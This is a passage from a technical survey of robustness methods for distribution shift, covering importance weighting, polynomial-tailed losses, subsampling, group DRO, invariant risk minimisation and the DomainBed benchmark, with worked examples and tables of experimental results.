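Here n is the number of examples and γ* is the largest possible minimum margin. D(p*‖w) measures how far the weights, scaled to sum to 1, are from p*, which gives each example's share in forming the maximum-margin separator. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not the solution it reaches. Xu and colleagues also proved that the weights do not affect the final margin of certain neural networks if weight decay shrinks to zero and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

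A small example shows how the effect of the weights fades. Suppose a positive example is at (1, 0) and a negative one is at (0, −1). Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed data points (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their margins are the model's two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. The first example has weight 1 and the second has weight w.

When the margins are large, gradient descent on cross-entropy increases θ₁ at the rate e^(−θ₁) and θ₂ at the rate w·e^(−θ₂). After t steps, θ₁ is about ln t and θ₂ is about ln t + ln w. A weight of 8 therefore adds only about 2.1 to the second margin, however large both margins become. Starting from zero with steps of size 1, the direction of (θ₁, θ₂) is about 52 degrees from the first axis after a thousand steps and 49 degrees after a million. It approaches 45 degrees, the same limit as with equal weights.

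### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of cross-entropy makes the weights ineffective, and that the size of the network is not to blame. They replace the tail with one that falls as a power of the margin m:

- ℓ(m) = 1/(m − β + 1)^α if m ≥ β
- ℓ(m) = ℓ_left(m) if m < β

The exponent α is positive, and ℓ_left can be any function that makes the whole loss smooth, convex and decreasing. In the experiments, ℓ_left is a rescaled logistic loss and β is 1, so the loss is 1/m^α for margins m above 1. With α = 1, the loss at a margin of 10 is 0.1, while the logistic loss is about 0.00005.

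On linearly separable data, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction that solves

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ/(yᵢ θ·xᵢ)^α subject to ‖θ‖ = 1 and yᵢ θ·xᵢ > 0 for every i

This direction does not depend on the starting point, on β or on ℓ_left, but it does depend on the weights. In the example with two data points, write the direction as (cos φ, sin φ) and let α = 1. The quantity to minimise is

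1/cos φ + w/sin φ

The slope with respect to the angle φ is sin φ/cos²φ − w cos φ/sin²φ, which is zero when tan φ = ∛w. The angle is therefore 45 degrees with equal weights (w = 1) and about 63 degrees with w = 8. Cross-entropy ends at 45 degrees in both cases.

This difference can change a prediction. The input (1, −0.7) scores positive under the 45-degree model and negative under the 63-degree model, so the extra weight on the negative example makes the model classify more inputs as negative. For other exponents α, the tangent of the angle is w^(1/(α+2)). Raising α from 1 to 2 reduces the angle to about 59 degrees, and as α grows further the angle approaches the 45 degrees that cross-entropy gives.

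### Why the weights need to be cubed

Given the cube root, ordinary importance weights appear too small for this loss. Wang and colleagues analysed a label shift in which the training data contain τ examples of the common class for each example of the rare one, while the test data are balanced. The two classes form clusters with perpendicular centres. The data have so many features that the noise in different examples is also nearly perpendicular. Each example therefore acts much like a separate axis in the calculation above.

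With α = 1, a rare example with weight w ends up with a margin about w^(1/3) times that of a common one, and it pulls the model towards its class centre more strongly by the same factor. Since there are τ times as many common examples, the two classes have equal influence when w^(1/3) = τ, or w = τ³. If common examples outnumber rare ones ten to one, each rare example needs a weight of 1,000. A weight of 10 would leave the rare class with less than a quarter of the common class's influence.

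With weights between τ³/2 and 2τ³, Wang and colleagues proved that the test error is very likely to be at most

exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/(τd))

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of features, ‖μ‖ the distance of each class centre from the origin, and c a constant. In the same setting, the maximum-margin separator has a test error of at least 1/8 if τ is larger than a constant times √n‖μ‖²/√d. It then misclassifies at least a quarter of the rare class. The assumptions are demanding: in their simulation, 100 training examples had a million features each.

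### Results with neural networks

Wang and colleagues then trained networks without weight decay on two image tasks until they fitted every training example. The first task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. The second was to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, using 2% of the training set, which included only 33 photographs of blond men. Both test sets were balanced. The larger weights in the table are importance weights raised to the power 3/2 for cats and dogs and squared for CelebA, with α = 1 throughout.

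| Weights and training | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial tail | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Importance weights | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Larger weights | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Importance weights, early stopping | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Larger weights, early stopping | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

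For fully trained networks, weights helped only when the loss had a polynomial tail, and larger weights helped more. Without weights, the polynomial-tailed loss did worse than cross-entropy on both tasks. When Wang and colleagues also tuned α and the power of the weights, accuracy on cats and dogs reached 67.3%, more than 9 points above cross-entropy with importance weights and about 7 points above cross-entropy without weights.

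Early stopping worked as well as the new loss on CelebA. Cross-entropy with importance weights reached 84.9% when training stopped at the best validation accuracy. The fully trained network with the polynomial tail and larger weights reached 82.7%. The new loss is therefore most useful when someone wants or needs to fit all the training data.

### Weights that change during training

Some methods update the weights during training, for example to give more weight to the examples that currently have the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that this often makes no difference either. Their theorems cover any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses, including group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

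When a linear model is trained with squared error, each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly. Reweighting the examples therefore changes the parameters during training but not their final values, provided the training error goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues extended this result to very wide networks, whose predictions end up arbitrarily close to those of unweighted training (ERM) as the width grows.

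With the logistic loss, a reweighted linear model still provably converges to the maximum-margin separator if each example's weight settles at a value above zero. The proof does not extend to wide networks without weight decay, because their parameters grow without limit and the approximation it uses no longer holds. With weight decay, a wide network trained to a very low loss provably agrees with a maximum-margin model wherever that model is confident enough.

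These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, because the negative theorems cover squared error and the logistic loss, and Zhai and colleagues recommend the polynomial tail as one way to avoid the failure. One of their theorems extends the benefit of the polynomial tail to weights that change during training, as long as they converge to positive values. The title of their paper is broader than the mathematics, which assumes linearly independent inputs or very wide networks, small steps, and training that continues until the model fits the data or, with weight decay, converges.

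Ordinary networks may not behave like the very wide ones in the theory, whose parameters hardly move from their starting values. But Zhai and colleagues note that on many realistic datasets, reweighting methods have improved little on ERM, even with early stopping.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Weights can have a lasting effect if the model never fits all the training data. Suppose the same input appears nine times with the label +1 and once with the label −1. Minimizing cross-entropy gives +1 a probability of 0.9 with equal weights and 0.5 if the −1 example has a weight of 9. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that in a linear model, the weights determine the part of the solution that comes from examples the model cannot separate.

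Weight decay works in a similar way, by keeping the parameters too small for the loss to approach zero. In the example with two signed data points and w = 8, adding λ(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the sum of the weighted cross-entropies gives these directions:

| Weight decay λ | Angle from the first axis |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 50° |
| 0.01 | 58° |
| 1 | 78° |

The same example weight can thus have very different effects depending on a setting unrelated to the distribution shift. This puzzled Byrd and Lipton, since importance weights are supposed to depend only on the two distributions. In their experiments, weight decay restored some of the importance weights' influence, but dropout did not, presumably because it doesn't stop the parameters from growing. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, also preserved some influence even after 1,000 passes, for reasons they could not explain.

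Zhai and colleagues' theorems imply that weight decay has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. They illustrated this with a linear model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With λ = 0.05 in the notation used here, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters. With λ = 5, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed.

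### Adjusting the logits

Another approach adjusts the logits inside the loss according to how common each class is. An additive adjustment subtracts a constant a from the margin m of each rare example, so the example needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. But for large margins, cross-entropy is about e^(−m), and e^(−(m − a)) equals e^a · e^(−m). Subtracting 2.1 from the margin is therefore equivalent to giving the example a weight of about 8, and the adjustment's influence on the final direction disappears just as a weight's does.

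A multiplicative adjustment to the margin does change the final direction. If the loss uses half the actual margin for the second data point in the earlier example, gradient descent makes θ₂ twice as large as θ₁. The angle is then about 63 degrees, the same as with the polynomial tail and a weight of 8.

In practice the additive version can still work better. On cats and dogs, Wang and colleagues got 66.9% with an additive adjustment, 60.2% with a multiplicative one and 69.3% with both. The theory describes the limit of endless training, and these networks were evidently far from it. Tuning also mattered a great deal. The combined version reached only 58.6% when they searched the range of settings its inventors recommended.

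### Discarding examples instead of weighting them

The negative theorems require every weight to stay positive, so they don't cover a weight of zero. Giving an example zero weight removes it, which can move the maximum-margin separator if the separator depended on it. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of balancing the data. Reweighting draws training examples so that each group or class appears equally often, while subsampling discards examples until all groups or classes are the same size.

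They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments and chose the best by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the average worst-group test accuracy and the same average when they allowed neither early stopping nor strong weight decay.

| Training method | Best settings | No early stopping, weak weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% |
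| Reweighting classes | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| Subsampling classes | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |

With the best settings, reweighting groups and subsampling them perform equally well. Without early stopping and strong weight decay, reweighting loses 12 points and is only about 2 points better than ERM, much as the theory predicts. Subsampling loses only 1.5 points. It is also more than six times faster per pass because it uses so few examples.

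Early stopping can make reweighting resemble subsampling, because training may end before many examples from the largest groups have been used. In one epoch on CelebA with the groups sampled equally often, each photograph of a blond man appears about 29 times on average, but only about 44% of the photographs in the two largest groups appear at all.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers another explanation. The maximum-margin separator depends on the examples closest to the boundary, and a larger group is likely to have examples farther from its centre. If distances from a group's centre fall off exponentially, the most distant of 10,000 examples is typically about 9.2 units away, and the most distant of 100 about 4.6. In one dimension, the boundary halfway between the two groups' nearest examples then moves about 2.3 units towards the smaller group. Discarding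 examples until both groups have 100 removes this shift, while reweighting them leaves the boundary where it is.

Discarding data can hurt performance. Balancing the groups in Waterbirds leaves 224 of 4,795 images, which is enough partly because the network has already trained on ImageNet. On MultiNLI, subsampling groups reached 68.9%, while group DRO reached 78.0% using all the data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI, a negation word, affects only a small part of the data, so losing examples hurts more than breaking the correlation helps. Subsampling classes alone did worse than ERM on average, perhaps because it can remove most of a tiny group.

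In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the reduced CelebA set, subsampling also beat the new loss for the worst group. Cross-entropy on 132 photographs, 33 from each group, reached 72.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the tuned polynomial tail on all 3,255. The subsampling result varied a lot between runs, but its standard error of 8.6 points is less than half the gap.

### Finding the exceptions without group labels

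Balancing groups requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training a first model with ERM for a limited time and collecting the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model on the full data, with each misclassified example repeated a fixed number of times.

On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19% of the list but only about 1% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image on the list with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%, so the particular images hardly mattered. Updating the list every ten passes over the training data lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1%.

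| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Just Train Twice, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% |

Repeating an example is the same as weighting it, so these gains should also depend on early stopping and weight decay. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which favoured longer training and weaker weight decay, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The method therefore still needs a few group labels for validation. About 120 labelled images were enough on Waterbirds, but with about 60, accuracy fell to 76.0%.

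Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same four datasets and found almost no advantage for Just Train Twice, which averaged 74.1% against 73.5% for ERM. Most of the change from the earlier result comes from the baseline, because their tuned ERM model reached 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.2%. Reweighting the classes, which needs neither a first model nor group labels for training, did better than both methods.

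The first model's training also has to stop before it fits every example, or there are no misclassified examples left to repeat. Kumar's blurring test avoids this problem because it works on a fully trained network. It flagged 462 Waterbirds images, only 169 of which had mismatched backgrounds. The retrained network still improved considerably, probably because extra weight on images with matching backgrounds does little harm.

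Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a small training set instead. They first train a network with more weight on the examples it already fits well, so that it learns mainly the shortcut. They then train a second network with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its logits, which pushes it towards other features. Each image gets a difficulty score from each network. Training with plain ERM on a selected 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy about 11 points higher than standard ERM.

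Their argument for two scores also helps explain why the first stage of Just Train Twice works. They proved that if the shortcut is strong and common enough, a simplified network's expected loss early in training is below ln 2 on examples that fit the shortcut and above ln 2 on the exceptions. A high early loss therefore shows that an image has an unusual background, but is a poor measure of how hard the bird is to recognise.

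### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned useful features of the object itself. Retraining only the last layer changes how much weight each feature gets without changing the features. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the features on one part of the training data and the final classifier on another. This method performed consistently well against group DRO and Just Train Twice, whether group labels were available for training or only for validation. The only setting it adds is how to divide the data.

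Training the new last layer on held-out data matters because the features may already separate the classes perfectly on the examples the network was trained on. A new last layer could then fit all of those examples, and weighting them would lose its effect, just as it does in the full network. The features don't separate new examples perfectly, so fitting one group better is more likely to mean fitting another worse.

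This is not guaranteed, since the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and can fit a small held-out set perfectly. Deep feature reweighting uses held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, so it combines separate data with subsampling and does not rely on example weights here, despite its name.

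## Objectives for the worst case and for invariance across environments

Importance weights require knowing the test distribution, and balancing the groups amounts to guessing it. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) needs only a set of distributions that might occur, and minimises the highest expected loss over that set. Other objectives use training data from several sources and penalise a model for fitting some sources better than others. All of these objectives can keep cross-entropy as the loss on each example and change only how those losses are combined.

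### The worst distribution near the training data

If 𝒬 is the set of distributions to guard against, DRO minimises

max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let 𝒬 contain every distribution whose f-divergence from the training distribution P is at most ρ. The divergence is

D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(w(x, y))]

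where w = q/p is the importance weight of an example and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. DRO therefore amounts to importance weighting with the most damaging weights that the limit ρ allows. With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, the limit applies to the variance of the weights.

The first section compared two models on ten examples. The first model had a loss of 0.5 on every example, and the second had a loss of 0 on nine examples and 4 on the tenth. ERM selects the second model because its average loss is lower. With ρ = 0.02, the worst distribution raises the tenth example's weight from 10% to 16%, which raises the second model's expected loss from 0.4 to 0.64. The first model's expected loss is 0.5 under any weights, so DRO selects the first model.

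Nobody has to search for the worst weights directly. For a family of divergences with a parameter k above 1, where k = 2 is the one just used, Duchi and Namkoong show that the worst-case loss equals

min over η of { (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)^κ]^(1/κ) + η }, with κ = k/(k − 1)

Only losses above the threshold η count. Lowering k enlarges the set of distributions and puts more emphasis on the very highest losses.

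Conditional value at risk is the version with κ = 1. At level α it is the average loss on the worst share α of the examples:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + E_P[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α }

For α = 0.2, CVaR_α is 0.5 for the first model and 2 for the second. CVaR_α is an upper bound on the average loss of any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, so minimizing it limits the loss on minorities of that size even if nobody has identified them.

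Guarding against large shifts takes more data. For k of 2 or more, the error in minimising the worst-case loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. At k = 1.25 it shrinks only as n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many. Duchi and Namkoong proved that no other method can improve these rates by more than logarithmic factors. In their experiments, DRO lowered the loss on difficult subpopulations but moderately worsened average performance. They have no general rule for choosing the divergence and ρ, but suggest comparing settings on deliberately dissimilar validation sets, made by dividing the training data, for example by label.

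### Mislabelled examples

A mislabelled example has a high loss precisely when the model predicts its true class, so an objective that concentrates on high losses can concentrate on errors in the data. Suppose every input clearly belongs to one of two classes, 5% of the labels are wrong at random, and the model gives probability q to the true class of every input. Minimising average cross-entropy then gives q = 0.95.

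Minimising conditional value at risk with α = 10% means minimising the average loss on the worst tenth of the data. As long as the model gives the correct label a probability q above 0.5, that tenth contains all the mislabelled examples, which make up half of it. The average of −log q and −log(1 − q) is lowest at q = 0.5, so the best model under this objective gives both labels equal probability for every input. The same errors affect ERM less because they make up only a twentieth of the examples it averages over.

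### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues restrict the set 𝒬 to mixtures of predefined groups. An average of group losses cannot exceed the highest of them, so the objective is simply

max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Scattered label errors do less damage here, because the objective can only reweight whole groups.

Training keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between two steps. One step multiplies each weight by an exponential of the group's loss and rescales the weights to sum to 1:

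q_g ← q_g e^(ηL_g) / Σₕ qₕ e^(ηLₕ)

The other is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and equal weights, and the step size η is 0.1. The update multiplies the first weight by 1.020 and the second by 1.105, which gives 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.69 after ten updates and 0.98 after fifty. In practice, the extra weight lowers the second group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. Sagawa and colleagues update the weights from small random batches, so training is less than 5% slower than with ordinary SGD.

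The table shows their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Group DRO setting | Waterbirds, training | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Few passes over the data | 74.2% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the network fits every training example, so group DRO has almost no training loss left to reduce. On CelebA, its worst-group test accuracy equaled ERM's, which is consistent with the earlier proof about reweighting. But on Waterbirds it was 17 points higher than ERM's, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

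The strong weight decay was 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. At these strengths, the network can no longer fit every training example, and the objective determines which ones it fits. With ERM, it correctly classified only 35.7% of the training examples in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. Average test accuracy was also slightly higher with group DRO, at 96.6% compared with 95.7% for ERM.

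A small group can still have a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than a big one. With strong weight decay, the gap on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried minimising

max over g of { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and only 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell to 93.7%. On CelebA the adjustment gained only about a point.

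Group DRO also did better than sampling every group equally often. With both methods tuned, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% against 88.0% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 83.3% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 64.8% on MultiNLI. Equal sampling apparently overemphasised the rare group on MultiNLI, where it did slightly worse than ERM. For convex losses, the group DRO solution always minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, such weights may not exist.

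### The price of caution

A group with noisier labels than the others can determine the worst-case objective by itself. If 30% of the labels in one group are random errors, no model can get its average cross-entropy on that group below 0.61. A model with a loss of 0.6 on a second, error-free group then scores as well as one with a loss of 0 there, because only the noisy group's loss counts. Subtracting a baseline from each group's loss, such as the lowest loss attainable on that group, would avoid this, but the baseline has to be known or estimated.

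In August 2026, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived bounds that express the cost of caution for a related kind of DRO. They measure shifts by Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Unlike an f-divergence ball, a Wasserstein ball can include inputs that never occur in training. If the test distribution lies at distance d and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bounds on the excess test loss are

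ERM: L·d + C

DRO with radius r below d: L·(d − r) + B(r) + C′

C and C′ include the error from limited data, and B(r) is a penalty that grows with the radius. If d is 3, a radius of 2 cuts the shift term by two-thirds. Increasing the radius beyond 3 doesn't reduce the shift term further, because the ball already contains the test distribution, but it still increases B(r).

Li and colleagues found an example in which ERM's error actually grows in proportion to d, but a smaller upper bound for DRO does not prove that its error is lower than ERM's for a particular shift. The comparison also depends on knowing roughly how far the distribution will move. If people know the direction of the shift but badly underestimate its size, the bounds can instead favour robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss on the training distribution and then minimises how fast the loss can rise with distance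 from it.

### Relations that hold in every environment

The test distribution may not be a mixture of the training groups. In Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit task described earlier, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour does so 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% in testing. In any mixture of the two halves, colour is correct at least 80% of the time, so a model that performs well on the worst mixture still relies on colour.

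The two halves differ in how reliable colour is, and this difference is the useful information. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call such separate sources of training data "environments" (the domains of the earlier benchmarks) and look for relations that are the same in all of them.

One of their examples is a regression in which x₁ has variance v, y is x₁ plus noise of variance v, and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of y from both inputs is

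(x₁ + v·x₂)/(v + 1)

The coefficients on x₁ and x₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with v = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with v = 20. The best prediction of y from x₁ alone is x₁ itself in both environments. This prediction is less accurate in training than one that also uses x₂, but it is still correct if x₂ later loses its connection with y.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input such that one classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment at once. This is hard to compute, because checking each candidate representation means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, called IRMv1. If s is the model's score and Rₑ the average loss in environment e, it minimises

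Σₑ [ Rₑ(s) + λ (dRₑ(a·s)/da at a = 1)² ]

The penalty measures whether multiplying all the scores by the same factor would lower the loss in an environment. If the scores are too confident in one environment and too cautious in another, the penalty is positive in both.

Suppose a model uses only colour and assigns a probability of 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8, to the label that colour indicates. Its score has magnitude ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The slope in the penalty is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.9) = −0.087 in the first environment and +0.087 in the second, so the squared slopes add up to 0.015. A model that uses only shape, with a probability of 0.75, has a slope of zero in both environments. The cross-entropies in the two environments add up to 0.85 for the colour model and 1.12 for the shape model. The shape model therefore has the lower objective only if λ is above about 19.

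Over ten training runs each, ERM averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% in testing, while IRM averaged 70.8% and 66.9%. IRM's test accuracy was about six points below that of the network trained on grey digits, so IRM recovered most of the accuracy lost because of colour.

However, the tuning favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using a criterion that included test accuracy, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. According to *Fishr* (2021), IRM's settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a λ of about 91,257. Spectral decoupling's similar result on this task also depended on such tuning, though that method does not need environment labels.

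### Equal losses and matching features

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty called V-REx, on the variance of the losses between environments:

Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

On Colored MNIST, the model that uses only colour has losses of 0.34 and 0.51 in the two environments, and the model that uses only shape has a loss of 0.56 in both. A large enough β therefore favours shape, even though the shape model has the higher loss in both environments.

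A related objective in the same paper extends group DRO by allowing negative weights, down to a set limit. The weights must still sum to 1. With losses of 0.2 and 1.0 in two environments and a limit of −1, the largest weighted sum is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.2, or 1.8. If the lower loss fell to 0.1, this sum would rise to 1.9. The objective can thus favour making predictions worse in the environment where they are best. If the later shift is like the differences between training environments but larger, equal training losses suggest that the loss will not change much under that shift.

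Equal losses are the wrong goal when some environments have noisier labels. If 10% of labels are wrong in one environment and 30% in another, the lowest possible cross-entropies are 0.33 and 0.61, so V-REx can equalise the losses only by making the first higher than necessary. IRM has an advantage here because it does not require equal losses. V-REx has the advantage when only the distribution of inputs changes between environments. The relationship between inputs and labels is then the same everywhere, so IRM's invariance criterion gives no reason to prefer one prediction rule to another, but a penalty on unequal losses can still make a model with limited capacity fit rare inputs better.

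CORAL, a method from 2016, penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the features that enter the last layer, without using the labels. On Colored MNIST, half of the digits are red in every environment, so a network whose features encoded only colour would incur no penalty. Matching these statistics can also remove useful information. Suppose a feature equals the label, +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for others. Its mean is 0 in a hospital where half the patients have the disease and −0.8 where a tenth do, so CORAL penalises a perfect feature. CORAL makes more sense when class proportions are stable and the environments differ in something like the staining of tissue slides.

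### Proofs that IRM can fail

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with two kinds of hidden features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the average values of environmental features for each label differ between environments. The model's input is a mixture of the two. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so none of the failures it finds comes from a lack of examples.

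If the mixture is linear, a linear model trained with IRM uses only the invariant features when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it also relies on environmental features. For example, if backgrounds vary in 100 independent ways, IRM needs at least 101 environments. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

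The result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost identically to the ideal one on the training environments. On environments that differ enough from these, it makes nearly the same predictions as ERM, and if the environmental correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. Similar results hold for V-REx and several other alternatives. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, so training might still find a better one, but the objective barely favours it.

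Kamath and colleagues found a failure with just two binary features, like the shape and colour of a digit. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but 10% in testing. The loss is half the squared error on the score. The sign of each model's score always follows shape. The table gives the size of the score and the model's expected losses.

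| | Score when shape and colour agree | Score when they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version depends more on colour than ERM does. Its penalty measures only whether multiplying all the scores by one common factor would improve them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the first environment, the best score is 0.95 when shape and colour agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The practical model is slightly too confident when they agree and too cautious when they disagree, so scaling all its scores up or down would not help. The errors also cancel in the second environment. Adding environments does not solve the problem if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time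 in all of them.

Ideal IRM requires the right score for each value of the representation separately, so it would rule out this model. But when several invariant predictors exist, even ideal IRM may not choose the one that does best in the worst environment, because it chooses the one with the lowest training loss.

Small samples cause another problem. When shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three training environments, and colour does so 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the practical version with an infinite penalty finds the correct rule. When Kamath and colleagues changed these percentages by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might, the only solution left was to predict zero for every input. A finite penalty weight λ is less fragile, but nobody has a principled way to choose it.

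Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks with 100 random combinations of settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRM had clearly lower test losses than ERM. But when they selected a network using only the training environments, it did worse in testing than a constant prediction of zero. On a version with the percentages in the table, IRM and ERM did about equally well. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on another coloured-digit task, using its inventors' code, and found no improvement over ERM.

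IRM and V-REx have the same problem as group DRO when the network can fit every label. If every margin is 10, the slope in the IRM penalty has a magnitude of about 0.0005 and the loss is close to zero in every environment, so neither method has much influence on training, whichever features the network uses.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but they had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. Its first version had nine methods, including ERM, group DRO, IRM and CORAL, and seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as the four styles of picture in PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held back one domain at a time for testing, trained on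 the others with 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone who knows nothing about the test domain can choose settings in two ways, which rest on different assumptions. One is to hold back some images from every training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them, which assumes that the test domain will be similar to the training domains. The other is to leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings that do best on the domains left out, and then retrain on all of them. This treats the domains as random draws from a larger population. For comparison, DomainBed also selects models on the test domain itself, with at most 20 checks per method and no early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this third way a valid benchmark, and argue that a method is incomplete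 until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

With the first procedure, their ERM networks beat the best published results on four common datasets:

| Dataset | Best earlier result | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Most earlier studies of PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18, while DomainBed fine-tuned the larger ResNet-50 and randomly altered the training images, so comparing its results with the earlier ones is not a fair test of the objectives. The comparison within DomainBed is more informative because every method used the same network and images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods on all the datasets. The way they selected models also affected accuracy. ERM averaged 67.0% when they selected on the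 training domains, 63.8% when they left out each training domain in turn, and 68.9% when they used the test domain. A study that tuned a new method on test data and ERM on training data could therefore report a gain of nearly two points even if the new objective were no better.

### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods, including IRM, CORAL and Just Train Twice, by training more than 85,000 models. The experiments used six image datasets in which the researchers could control an attribute other than the label, such as the colour of a shape or the hospital that supplied a slide. In one set of experiments, the attribute was correlated with the label in training but not in testing. In another, some of its values were rare in training, and in a third, some were missing from training.

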